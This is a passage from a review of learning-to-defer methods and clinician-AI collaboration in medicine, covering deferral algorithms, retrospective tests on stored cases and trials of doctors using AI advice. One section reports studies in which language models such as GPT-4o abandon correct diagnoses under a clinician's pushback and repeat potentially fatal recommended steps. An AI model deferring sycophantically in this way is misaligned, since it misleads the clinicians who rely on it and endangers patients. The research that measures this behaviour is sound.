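Training such a system by multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice is the obvious approach, but it can favor the wrong expert. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is therefore the first expert without advice. One version of the multiplied loss scores the first expert worse, at 0.60 compared with 0.40 for the second, because it counts the harmful advice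 against the first expert even though that advice would not be chosen. Montreuil and colleagues replaced the multiplied loss with a consistent method and tested it without clinicians on two datasets, one of them a fact-checking benchmark.

### Using an answer without adopting it

Ordinary deferral adopts the expert's answer unchanged, so it loses the useful information in answers that are wrong in a predictable way. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth their price, but they could be once the system subtracts the usual excess.

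A medical equivalent would be a technician who overestimates the share of blood that the heart pumps out by 6 percentage points on average. Suppose the remaining scatter adds 9 to the technician's average squared error, the software's average squared error is 30, and asking the technician adds a penalty of 10. The technician's raw answer has an error of 36 + 9 = 45. The penalty brings the total to 55, which is more than 30, so the system should not ask. If the system first subtracts 6 points from the technician's answer, the total falls to 9 + 10 = 19, so it should ask.

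The system in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* learns how to correct experts' answers as it runs. Its early corrections are poor and make good experts look worse than they are, so it allows for this before it stops asking an expert. In tests on four data streams, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used answers unchanged. It handles only numerical predictions, and its guarantee assumes that the true value becomes known every time and that asking does not alter it. A heart measurement could meet the second condition, but a prediction that a patient will deteriorate would not if staff respond by treating the patient.

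Sometimes neither the model nor the human knows enough to be right alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a task that has four possible answers, where the correct one depends on two yes-or-no facts. The model sees one fact and the human sees the other. If all four combinations are equally common, and each decision-maker always assumes that the unseen fact is "no", each is right half the time. Even a perfect rejector, which picks whichever of them is right, reaches only 75% accuracy, because both are wrong when both facts are "yes". A system that received the human's fact and combined it with its own would always be right. Passing a case from software to a doctor who never sees the software's findings can therefore lose information that the two could have combined.

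### Deferring now or later

During a course of treatment, the system can hand the decision to a clinician now, later or not at all. A rule that considers only the current decision may hand over too late. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that recommends continuing with pills when the clinician would switch to an injection. The pills may look adequate now but lead to a worse result months later.

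Their method compares handing over now with letting the model act for one more step, and allows for later handovers in both cases. It works as follows:

1. From past records, estimate how patients' conditions change under each treatment. The records leave this uncertain, so draw many plausible versions of the estimate.
2. In each version, calculate the expected long-term result if the clinician decides now, minus a cost c for the clinician's time, and the expected result if the model decides now.
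3. Defer if the share of versions that favour the clinician exceeds a threshold, τ.

If 70 of 100 versions favour the clinician, the system defers when τ is 0.6 but not when it is 0.8. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller c in critical care than in chronic illness, so that the system hands over more readily. The method also lets the pattern of illness change over time. In their tests, which all used simulations or existing records, this improved the balance between long-term results and the number of deferrals.

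### Does the human stay the same?

The best rule for deferring depends on the human's accuracy, which the algorithm learns from decisions made before its installation. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) describes the underlying assumption that the human is a fixed decision-maker who does not learn. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), however, cites a growing body of research in which AI systems readily influence the people who work with them.

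The rule uses clinicians' accuracy on each kind of case, so the harder mix of cases they will see is not a problem in itself. But the rule can choose wrongly if their accuracy on the same kind of case changes. A senior with a queue of difficult scans might be slower and more tired, or might read a scan differently knowing that the software was unsure. A junior who no longer sees easy cases may lose practice. Even a small change can reverse the choice. If the senior in the example above is right 87% of the time instead of 93%, the result after the fee is 0.79, and the model should have kept the case.

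Staff also change. Madras and colleagues suggest training the algorithm on decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This would capture the mistakes of a typical junior clinician reasonably well, but perhaps not those of the particular junior on duty.

### Does anyone know the right answer?

Training also requires the correct answer for every case. A biopsy can provide one, but doctors mostly take biopsies from patients whose cases already look suspicious. Where the "correct" answer is a panel's majority vote, the algorithm learns who agrees with the panel, so it will defer to a senior who shares the panel's mistakes.

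For treatment decisions, the records show what happened after the treatment the doctor chose, but nobody can observe what would have happened after the other one, so the records do not contain a correct answer. Comparing patients who received different treatments can mislead, because doctors choose for reasons they may not write down. If they give a strong antibiotic to the patients who look sickest, and nobody records how patients look, the antibiotic will appear to cause deaths. Statisticians call an unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome a hidden confounder.

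Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), adapted the Mozannar–Sontag loss to this problem. They assume that hidden causes change the odds of treatment by at most a factor Λ. If Λ is 2 and the odds based on a patient's record are even, the true odds lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. This assumption gives lower and upper bounds on the average outcome of each treatment for patients with a given record.

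The cost of choosing a treatment is the other treatment's upper bound minus the chosen treatment's lower bound, which is the most that the choice could lose. In the cautious version of the method, the cost of deferring is the lower bound for the treatment the doctor did not choose, minus the outcome that the patient actually had. The table applies these formulas to two invented patients, with outcomes scored from 0 to 100 and higher scores better:

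| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds if treated | 60 to 80 | 40 to 55 |
| Bounds if untreated | 50 to 70 | 65 to 80 |
| What happened | Doctor treated, outcome 75 | Doctor treated, outcome 50 |
| Cost of treating | 70 − 60 = 10 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cost of not treating | 80 − 50 = 30 | 55 − 65 = −10 |
| Cost of deferring | 50 − 75 = −25 | 65 − 50 = 15 |
| Cheapest option | Defer | Do not treat |

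For patient A, the bounds on the average outcomes overlap, so we cannot tell from the data which treatment is better, and the doctor's choice turned out well. For patient B, the worst average outcome without treatment is better than the best with it, so the algorithm learns to decide such cases itself.

Ghoummaid and Shalit proved that when the bounds are correct, choosing the option with the lowest cost does at least as well as the doctor. They tested the method on data from a trial with premature infants, using simulated outcomes and an artificial expert who made perfect decisions for about 59% of cases. The combined system did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, which suggests that it had learned which cases the expert decided well. But the true Λ cannot be determined from the data, and the method works only for the doctors whose decisions are in the records, and only if they keep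 deciding as before.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that the cost of deferring depends on a single patient's outcome, which is partly luck. If patient A had been unlucky and scored 35, the cost of deferring would have been 15 and treating would have had the lowest cost, even though the doctor made the same decision on the same evidence. They base deferral on how far the two ranges overlap, and report better results than earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Their method still assumes that hidden confounding stays within a limit and that the doctor would take the recorded action.

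### The "no free lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule for choosing between the doctor and the software is safe in every setting if it doesn't use records of both on the same patients. This includes the rule of following whichever is more confident, which a hospital might prefer if such records are hard to obtain.

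The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions where all errors count equally and decision-makers give calibrated probabilities. Calibrated means that, of the patients a decision-maker gives a 30% chance of disease, 30% have it. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a decision. If the rule is never less accurate than the least accurate decision-maker in any setting, it must always follow the same decision-maker, except when another is completely certain.

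The method of proof produces small counterexamples. In this one, a doctor and a piece of software assess 240 patients:

| Patients | Have the disease? | Doctor's estimate | Software's estimate | Decision of the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | 60% | 30% | No disease (wrong) |
| 20 | No | 60% | 0% | No disease (right) |
| 70 | No | 0% | 30% | No disease (right) |
| 30 | Yes | 30% | 60% | No disease (wrong) |
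| 20 | No | 0% | 60% | No disease (right) |
| 70 | No | 30% | 0% | No disease (right) |

Both are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 50 patients a 60% chance of having the disease, and 30 of them have it. Each alone makes 50 errors. Following the more confident of the two produces 60 errors, because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is, so the rule misses every sick patient. Averaging the two estimates also produces 60 errors.

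The rule fails because a probability that is calibrated on its own need not stay calibrated once the other opinion is known. All the patients to whom the doctor gives 60% and the software 30% are sick. Anyone with records of both estimates and the true diagnoses would notice this and could classify all 240 patients correctly. Learning to defer uses that kind of joint record, so the theorem does not rule it out. The theorem also does not apply when errors are independent, but this can rarely be guaranteed when a doctor and software examine the same patient.

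The exception for certainty allows a modest form of teamwork, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrules only when certain. If the doctor decides and the software overrules only when its estimate is 0%, the errors in the example fall from 50 to 30. Near-certainty is not enough for the guarantee, because even an estimate of 95% could be badly wrong among the cases where the doctor disagrees.

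The theorem shows only that each simple rule fails in some setting, which a hospital may never meet, and not that such rules usually fail. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for questions with more than two answers, for restricted kinds of data or for other ways of counting errors. When error is measured as squared error, averaging the doctor's and the software's probabilities is never worse than using the less accurate of the two. But for yes-or-no decisions, separate evidence that the doctor and the software are each accurate and well calibrated does not guarantee that a rule for combining them will do even as well as the less accurate one.

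## Tests on stored cases: would a routing rule have done better?

A researcher can test a routing rule without changing anyone's care by using past cases that have a known answer and a clinician's recorded decision. The researcher runs the software on these cases and applies the rule. The software's answer counts for the cases assigned to it, and the clinician's recorded decision counts for the rest. The researcher then compares the total errors with those the software or the clinicians would have made alone.

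Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old scans with known diagnoses. The software is wrong on 70 of them, and the clinicians who first read them were wrong on 60. A rule gives 600 scans to the software, which makes 12 errors on them, and the other 400 to the clinicians, who made 28 errors on those. The rule would have made 40 errors, fewer than either alone, and the clinicians would have read 400 scans instead of 1,000. Researchers should set the rule using one group of cases and count its errors on another, because the cases used to set a rule make it look better than it is.

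### Moving doctors' effort to the hard images

Some early tests used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained software to predict which photographs doctors would disagree about, so that a clinic could send those for a second opinion. For more than 20% of the photographs in their main dataset, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

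Raghu and colleagues trained software to predict directly whether doctors would disagree about an image. The more obvious method is to train software to grade the images and treat an uncertain grade as a sign of likely disagreement, but this can mislead because doctors may know things that the photograph does not show. Suppose two equal-sized groups of patients have identical-looking images, and every doctor, knowing the patients' histories, refers the first group and clears the second. Grading software can only estimate a 50% chance of referral for each patient, which looks like maximum disagreement, although the doctors always agree. Software trained on disagreement would predict that they agree.

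In practice the gain was small. When given one image with high disagreement and one with low, the direct method ranked them correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best version of the obvious method. Doctors can also agree on a wrong answer, so Raghu and colleagues ran a second test on images that three doctors had discussed until they reached a consensus. The direct method and a ranking based on five doctors' grades did about equally well at ordering these images by how far individual doctors strayed from the consensus.

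*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) then used predictions of this kind to decide where doctors should spend their time. If doctors have time for one reading per image and the software reads half the images, two doctors can read each of the others. The researchers could test this on stored data because many doctors had graded each image.

Doctors alone were wrong on about 5.5% of images and the software alone on about 4%. The best division of the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Doctors were more likely than the software to be right on about 5% of the images, and a second doctor's reading removed further errors.

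The software made no errors on the 44% of images that the method ranked as safest for it. Raghu and colleagues found the size of that group by counting errors on the test images, but a clinic would have to set the cut-off beforehand and should expect a few errors. The results improved much more when the researchers ranked the images by the true error rates, which no clinic could know. Predicting these error rates better might therefore help more than making the grading program slightly more accurate.

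### Antibiotics with a known result for every drug

In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) tested a rule for choosing antibiotics for urinary infections. Laboratories test the bacteria against several antibiotics, so the records also cover treatments that the doctor did not choose. The results take days, so doctors have to prescribe without them. The researchers trained the software on 11,865 specimens collected in Boston between 2007 and 2013 and tested it on 3,941 from 2014 to 2016.

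In the test cases, doctors chose a drug that the bacteria resisted 11.9% of the time. They chose a second-line drug, which doctors try to reserve to slow the spread of resistance, 33.6% of the time. With one version of the software's rule, these figures were 8.9% and 30.4%. With another version, second-line drugs fell to 0.9% of choices and resisted drugs to 10.7%, still below the doctors' rate.

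Boominathan and colleagues then added "leave it to the doctor" as a fifth option beside the four drugs, with a small bonus for choosing it. Raising the bonus made the software defer more often. When it deferred 45% of cases, it chose an ineffective drug for the remaining cases less often than the doctors did, by 2.0 percentage points. When it deferred 85%, the difference was 3.1 points, so the software was keeping the cases on which doctors did worst.

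The total benefit still shrank at the higher deferral rate, from about 11 ineffective prescriptions avoided per 1,000 women (2.0% of 550) to about 5 (3.1% of 150). A hospital that mainly wants to avoid bothering its doctors with software advice would choose a higher deferral rate than one that wants as few ineffective prescriptions as possible. The comparison also doesn't account for doctors' other good reasons to avoid a drug, such as an allergy.

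### Mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, applied the design to the German screening programme. Their software scores each mammogram, reports the lowest-scoring ones as normal, flags the highest-scoring ones as suspicious and leaves the rest to the radiologist. The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training images. The researchers weighted the cases to match the mix in ordinary screening.

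A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. The software alone was worse on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%. The two combined reached 89.8% and 94.3%, and the software correctly cleared 63% of examinations. So software that is less accurate than a radiologist overall can still help if it is more accurate on the cases it keeps.

Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening with two readers had detected, so the figure of 87.2% is the share of those cancers that one reader finds. They also assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report and every warning from the software, although the planned system lets radiologists overrule both. Vara, a company that employs several of the researchers, paid for the study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a descendant of the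 system in live use.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC, a rejector for diagnostic software that a hospital cannot alter (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022). CoDoC uses only the confidence score that the software gives each case. It estimates how often the software and the clinicians were right in past cases with similar scores, and defers to the clinicians where they did better. Cancers are rare (there were 243 among the 12,169 cases used to fit the British version), so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid relying on a few patients.

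The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The existing system of two readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC decided which cases to pass to those readers, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity 96.9%. Dvijotham and colleagues report 66% less work for clinicians and 25% fewer false alarms. The specificities imply a smaller fall in false alarms, of about a fifth, from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer.

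The sensitivities are much lower than in the German study largely because the two teams defined a missed cancer differently. Dvijotham and colleagues counted cancers that were found up to 39 months later, including ones that no reader had noticed. Two readers together would have a sensitivity of 100% under the German definition.

On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial programs. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. When announcing the published version, Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings in which it had explored CoDoC as "hypothetical".

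Equally accurate methods can also use very different amounts of clinicians' time. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared two methods for detecting fluid around the lungs. Both had the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. Ordinary learning to defer referred 69% of patients to clinicians, while a version that accounted for uncertainty referred 36%. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for staging liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

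### Learning to defer with real radiologists' readings

Many tests of learning to defer use a simulated human, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings. Its main dataset, Collab-CXR, contains 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists had estimated the chance that each X-ray showed various findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, both with and without seeing an AI's estimates. Sun and colleagues used the 14 findings the AI had also assessed. They left the AI unchanged and trained only the rejector.

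They describe this as the first test of learning to defer on real medical data with human readings. The claim is true only in a narrow sense, because CoDoC and the antibiotic software had also learned from clinicians' recorded decisions.

To the usual choice between the AI and the radiologist, Sun and colleagues added a third option, in which the radiologist answers with the AI's estimates in view. Such guidance had helped the radiologists in some cases but not in others, so a rejector might learn when to offer it. They repeated the test on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, and measured accuracy as the share of questions answered correctly:

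| Who decides | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologists with AI guidance | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Learning to defer with guidance | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary learning to defer did no better than the AI alone. The third option raised accuracy from 92% to 97.5%, with radiologists answering 38% of the questions.

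These rates are per question, not per patient, and each question concerns one finding on one X-ray. With 14 questions per X-ray, 92% accuracy means an average of about 1.1 wrong answers per X-ray, and 97.5% means 0.35. If 38% of questions are deferred, radiologists may have to open more than 38% of the X-rays, because a radiologist who has to answer only five of the 14 questions still has to open the image.

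A rejector given only the name of the finding, with no information about the patient or the image, also reached 97.5%. Such a rejector is a fixed list that applies to every patient. It might send every question about fractures to a radiologist with AI guidance and leave every question about enlarged hearts to the AI. The improvement therefore came from knowing who is good at which finding, and a hospital could draw up a similar list from a table of past accuracy. With such a list, a radiologist would still have to open every X-ray. Identifying the difficult patients, which is what a junior doctor needs to do at night, added no measurable improvement here.

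The poor result for ordinary learning to defer is harder to explain. The AI was better than the unguided radiologists on some findings and worse on others, so even a fixed list assigning each finding to one or the other should have beaten both. Sun and colleagues suspect that the rejector learned chance patterns in a small dataset. If so, part of the gap of 5.5 percentage points is due to the comparator's poor training rather than the third option. Loss functions of the kind used in the theory of learning to defer also did worse than simpler ones, reaching at most 94.4% even with the third option.

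In this test, Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists' readings into a single estimate for each finding, because different combinations of radiologists had read different images and there was too little data to train a separate rejector for each person. Pooling cancels some individual mistakes, as it did for the diagnoses that Barnett and colleagues combined, but it also hides differences between readers. A hospital that passes a question to the radiologist on duty gets one person's answer, and the best list for a trainee may differ from the best list for a consultant.

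Accuracy on Collab-CXR varied by only about half a percentage point when Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. But every split drew on the same 324 X-rays, so this consistency is weak evidence about how the rejector would perform at another hospital.

The two larger datasets do little to fill the gap, because they contain radiologists' readings but none made with AI guidance. Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the guided radiologist by reversing some of the correct answers, at rates that varied by finding. The rejector detected the differences between findings that this simulation created, which confirms that the method can exploit such differences where they exist. Only the 324 X-rays in Collab-CXR show how real radiologists responded to guidance.

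### Agents that can also ask for information

Diagnostic agents based on language models can request a test instead of giving a diagnosis or deferring to a clinician. Wu and Rus (2026) evaluated one such agent in *Safe to Stop?*, using the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain. At each step, the agent proposes a diagnosis and a next test. A separate program estimates the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, then accepts the diagnosis, approves the test or passes the patient to a clinician. Tests cost between 0.2 units (repeating the vital signs) and 20 units (an MRI scan), and a clinician's review costs 10 units.

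The table compares three policies on 367 of the patients. In the first, the agent decides for itself when to stop. The second is the policy Wu and Rus propose. The third, which they chose purely for its low cost, ordered no tests.

| Policy | Patients wrongly diagnosed by the agent | Patients passed to a clinician | Cost if a review costs 5 | Cost if a review costs 10 | Cost if a review costs 25 |
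|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides when to stop | 30.8% | 0% | 8.14 | 8.14 | 8.14 |
| New policy | 13.3% | 21.2% | 4.51 | 5.57 | 8.75 |
| Lowest-cost policy | 17.2% | 15.0% | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.75 |

When a review costs 10 units, the new policy costs less than letting the agent decide when to stop. At 25 units it costs more, and the two break even at about 22. The lowest-cost policy cost the least at every review cost tested, but it misdiagnosed more patients than the new policy did.

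These totals include the cost of tests and reviews but not the harm of a wrong diagnosis, so a policy with more than twice as many errors can look cheaper. If each wrong diagnosis cost just 4 units, the price of an X-ray, the new policy would be cheaper than the agent's own stopping even with reviews at 25 units, provided the clinicians diagnosed the referred patients correctly. The study set a price for clinicians' reviews but did not specify or test their accuracy.

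Stored records also limit what an agent can learn by asking, because they contain no results for tests the original doctors never ordered. When Wu and Rus made the agent continue through all 12 tests, more than 60% of its requests at every step produced no result, and its error rate rose from 28% to 34%. In a working emergency department, the laboratory would have returned those results, so the rise is poor evidence that further testing does harm.

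Wu and Rus call their findings exploratory because they had seen the correct answers for the test patients while developing earlier versions. The average error rate also hid serious failures. The new policy diagnosed ten patients with nonspecific abdominal pain without referring them, and was wrong about all ten.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested more directly how language models choose between making a diagnosis, requesting one more piece of information and deferring to a clinician. The study presented each of 50 synthetic cases with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, for 200 situations in total. In 137 of them, the three models tested (Qwen, Gemini and GPT) did not all choose the same action. Even with all the evidence visible, Qwen requested more in half the cases.

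The researchers also tested Qwen on a version of the task in which it could only decide or abstain, and it made 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses. With the three-way choice, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong, which is 27 fewer correct diagnoses and two fewer wrong ones. The three-way choice avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses and lost 43 of the 105 correct ones, but changes in other cases partly offset both differences.

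The experiment can't show whether that is a bad trade-off, because no clinician handled the deferred cases. The synthetic cases come with correct diagnoses but no record of when deferring would have been the right choice, so Yang and Wu could count the deferrals but not judge whether they were appropriate.

### What recorded decisions leave out

Like learning to defer, these tests assume that clinicians would decide referred cases as they did before the software arrived. Leibig and colleagues planned to hide the software's assessment of referred mammograms to avoid biasing the radiologist, but the radiologist could still infer from the referral that the software had not confidently classified the scan as normal. In Collab-CXR, radiologists did respond to real AI estimates, but no rejector had selected the images.

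In the example of 1,000 scans, clinicians were wrong on 28 of the 400 referred scans, or 7%. If extra time per scan reduced that rate to 5%, total errors would fall from 40 to 32. If fatigue or misplaced trust in the software raised the rate to 12%, the total would be 60, the same as if clinicians had read every scan without the software. The stored decisions cannot show which is more likely.

Researchers also cannot tell from stored cases whether patients would have been better off. Finding a cancer earlier helps a woman only if earlier treatment changes the course of her disease, and an antibiotic that works in the laboratory may still fail in the patient. If the software flags a mammogram that both readers considered normal, there was probably no biopsy to show whether the woman had cancer. Even if a cancer appeared two years later, researchers cannot tell from the record what would have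 happened if the programme had recalled her at once.

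## Controlled experiments: how clinicians use a second opinion

A clinician who receives advice may accept it, ignore it or use only part of it, and researchers cannot tell which from stored decisions. They therefore run controlled experiments in which clinicians answer written cases or read images with known answers. Researchers can give every clinician the same cases and randomize who gets advice, when it arrives and whether it is right.

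A written case also supplies information that a clinician would normally have to gather. In the night case, the breathing rate would already be on the page, so the doctor would not have to decide whether to go and check it. Nobody interrupts, a wrong answer harms no one, and no senior has to be woken. Language models may also do unusually well on written cases because their training text contains many of them. Simulated consultations are closer to practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), live AI help raised the share of consultations with the right diagnosis among the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%.

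### Whether the AI or the doctor answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a language model helps doctors more before or after they have given their own answer. They recruited 70 US physicians, 39 residents and 31 attendings, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two doctors marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

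The assistant was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions. In the AI-first group (27 physicians, 108 cases), physicians saw the assistant's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the AI-second group (43 physicians, 146 cases), physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then pasted the case and their answers into the assistant, and revised or kept their answers after reading its response. In both groups, the assistant could compare its reasoning with the physician's and criticise each diagnosis.

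| Condition | Average score | Whose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources | 75% | AI-second group, before seeing the model's response |
| AI second | 82% | The same physicians, after seeing it |
| AI first | 85% | AI-first group |
| AI alone | 87% | The model, in a sample of 30 cases |

The trial had no separate group that used only the usual resources, so the rise from 75% to 82% was measured within the same physicians, and some of it may have come from looking at the case again. The advantage of AI first over usual resources comes from comparing randomised groups, but physicians who know they can revise an answer may put less effort into the first attempt. This does not seem to have mattered much here, because an earlier trial with the same cases found a median score of 74% with usual resources.

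Order made little difference to the total score. Clinicians scored 3 points higher with AI first (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher with AI first (interval 1.1 to 16). Each case also took slightly less time with AI first (631 seconds compared with 688), though chance could explain that difference. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of time and found no overall time saving from working with a language model.

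Revising after the AI's response usually helped. In the AI-second group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and all but one of those falls were by one point out of four.

Everett and colleagues credit the assistant's design for the improvement, because physicians in the earlier trial did not improve significantly with an unmodified model. But familiarity with generative AI may also explain part of the gain, since 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in this one.

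### How the doctor's answer changes the AI's

In the trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, the model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. It listed the clinician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second than when it answered first. It also listed all of the clinician's next steps in 52% of sampled cases when answering second, compared with 24% when answering first.

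Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this influence in 61 published cases. They tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, making 21 versions. Each version answered alone, after seeing an expert's reasoning that included the right diagnosis, and after seeing misleading reasoning that left it out. The expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that listed the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro.

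The gain helps patients less than it appears to, because a doctor who has already listed the right diagnosis learns little when the model repeats it. The loss falls on doctors who have missed the diagnosis, who most need a second opinion. In the rule for one case, showing the model a mistaken view lowers f, the share of wrong decisions that the second opinion corrects.

The misleading reasoning also included next steps that could harm the patient, some of which expert raters considered potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues then kept only the steps that a model recommended in more than half of its runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73% of the helpful steps experts had suggested.

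They also tested whether a model would abandon its own diagnosis when a clinician argued for another. GPT-4o always abandoned its diagnosis when it was wrong and the clinician was right, but it also did so 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. The corresponding figures for the versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning were about 27% and 6%.

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be. If GPT-4o then switches to the doctor's answer, the chance that the doctor is right rises only from 50% to 51%. If GPT-5 switches, the chance rises to about 80%, but most correct arguments do not change GPT-5's answer.

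For models that easily defer to clinicians, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before entering the clinician's. However, Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when doctors see it before forming their own view. Software could avoid both problems by recording the doctor's answer but withholding it from the model until the model has answered. A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In GPT-5, this restored the accuracy lost to misleading input. These results come from scripted input, and clinicians at work may express their views less clearly or argue less persistently.

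### Wrong advice that still helps

Advice can also improve a decision without being right. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the treating doctors' decisions, but not in several kinds of complex case.

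The researchers then gave each of 228 critical-care physicians four to six complex cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five specialists had already rated every treatment. Each physician received one of three kinds of advice, but answered one randomly chosen case without any.

| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
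| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those told which options to avoid. None of the three groups given advice differed significantly from physicians without advice, so the experiment does not establish that the model helped. It does show that physicians can do much better than the advice they receive.

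They managed this even though the recommendation influenced their choices. Physicians picked the exact treatment the model recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they saw the recommendation and 8.0% when they did not, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. When the recommendation was poor, the share choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, also rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though that rise could be due to chance. With poor advice, neighbouring treatments were top-rated far more often than those further away.

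Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, and suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reassess the patient. There is little direct support for that explanation. Of the 158 physicians who left comments, seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder or look again, including one who felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If the explanation is right, even advice to give the wrong treatment could help by making physicians reconsider, and tests on stored cases would underestimate the value of advice.

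### Juniors and seniors

Inexperienced clinicians seem to be more at risk from wrong advice, but it is less clear that they gain more from right advice. The clearest evidence of the risk comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. The researchers showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

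| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. If the same rates applied to any tool, the inexperienced radiologists would be about 5 percentage points less accurate than the very experienced ones with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, and nearly 10 points less accurate with one that is wrong 30% of the time. But radiologists might learn to distrust a tool that was wrong so often. The figures do not show how well each group would have done without suggestions.

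Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six written cases. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for a randomly chosen group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

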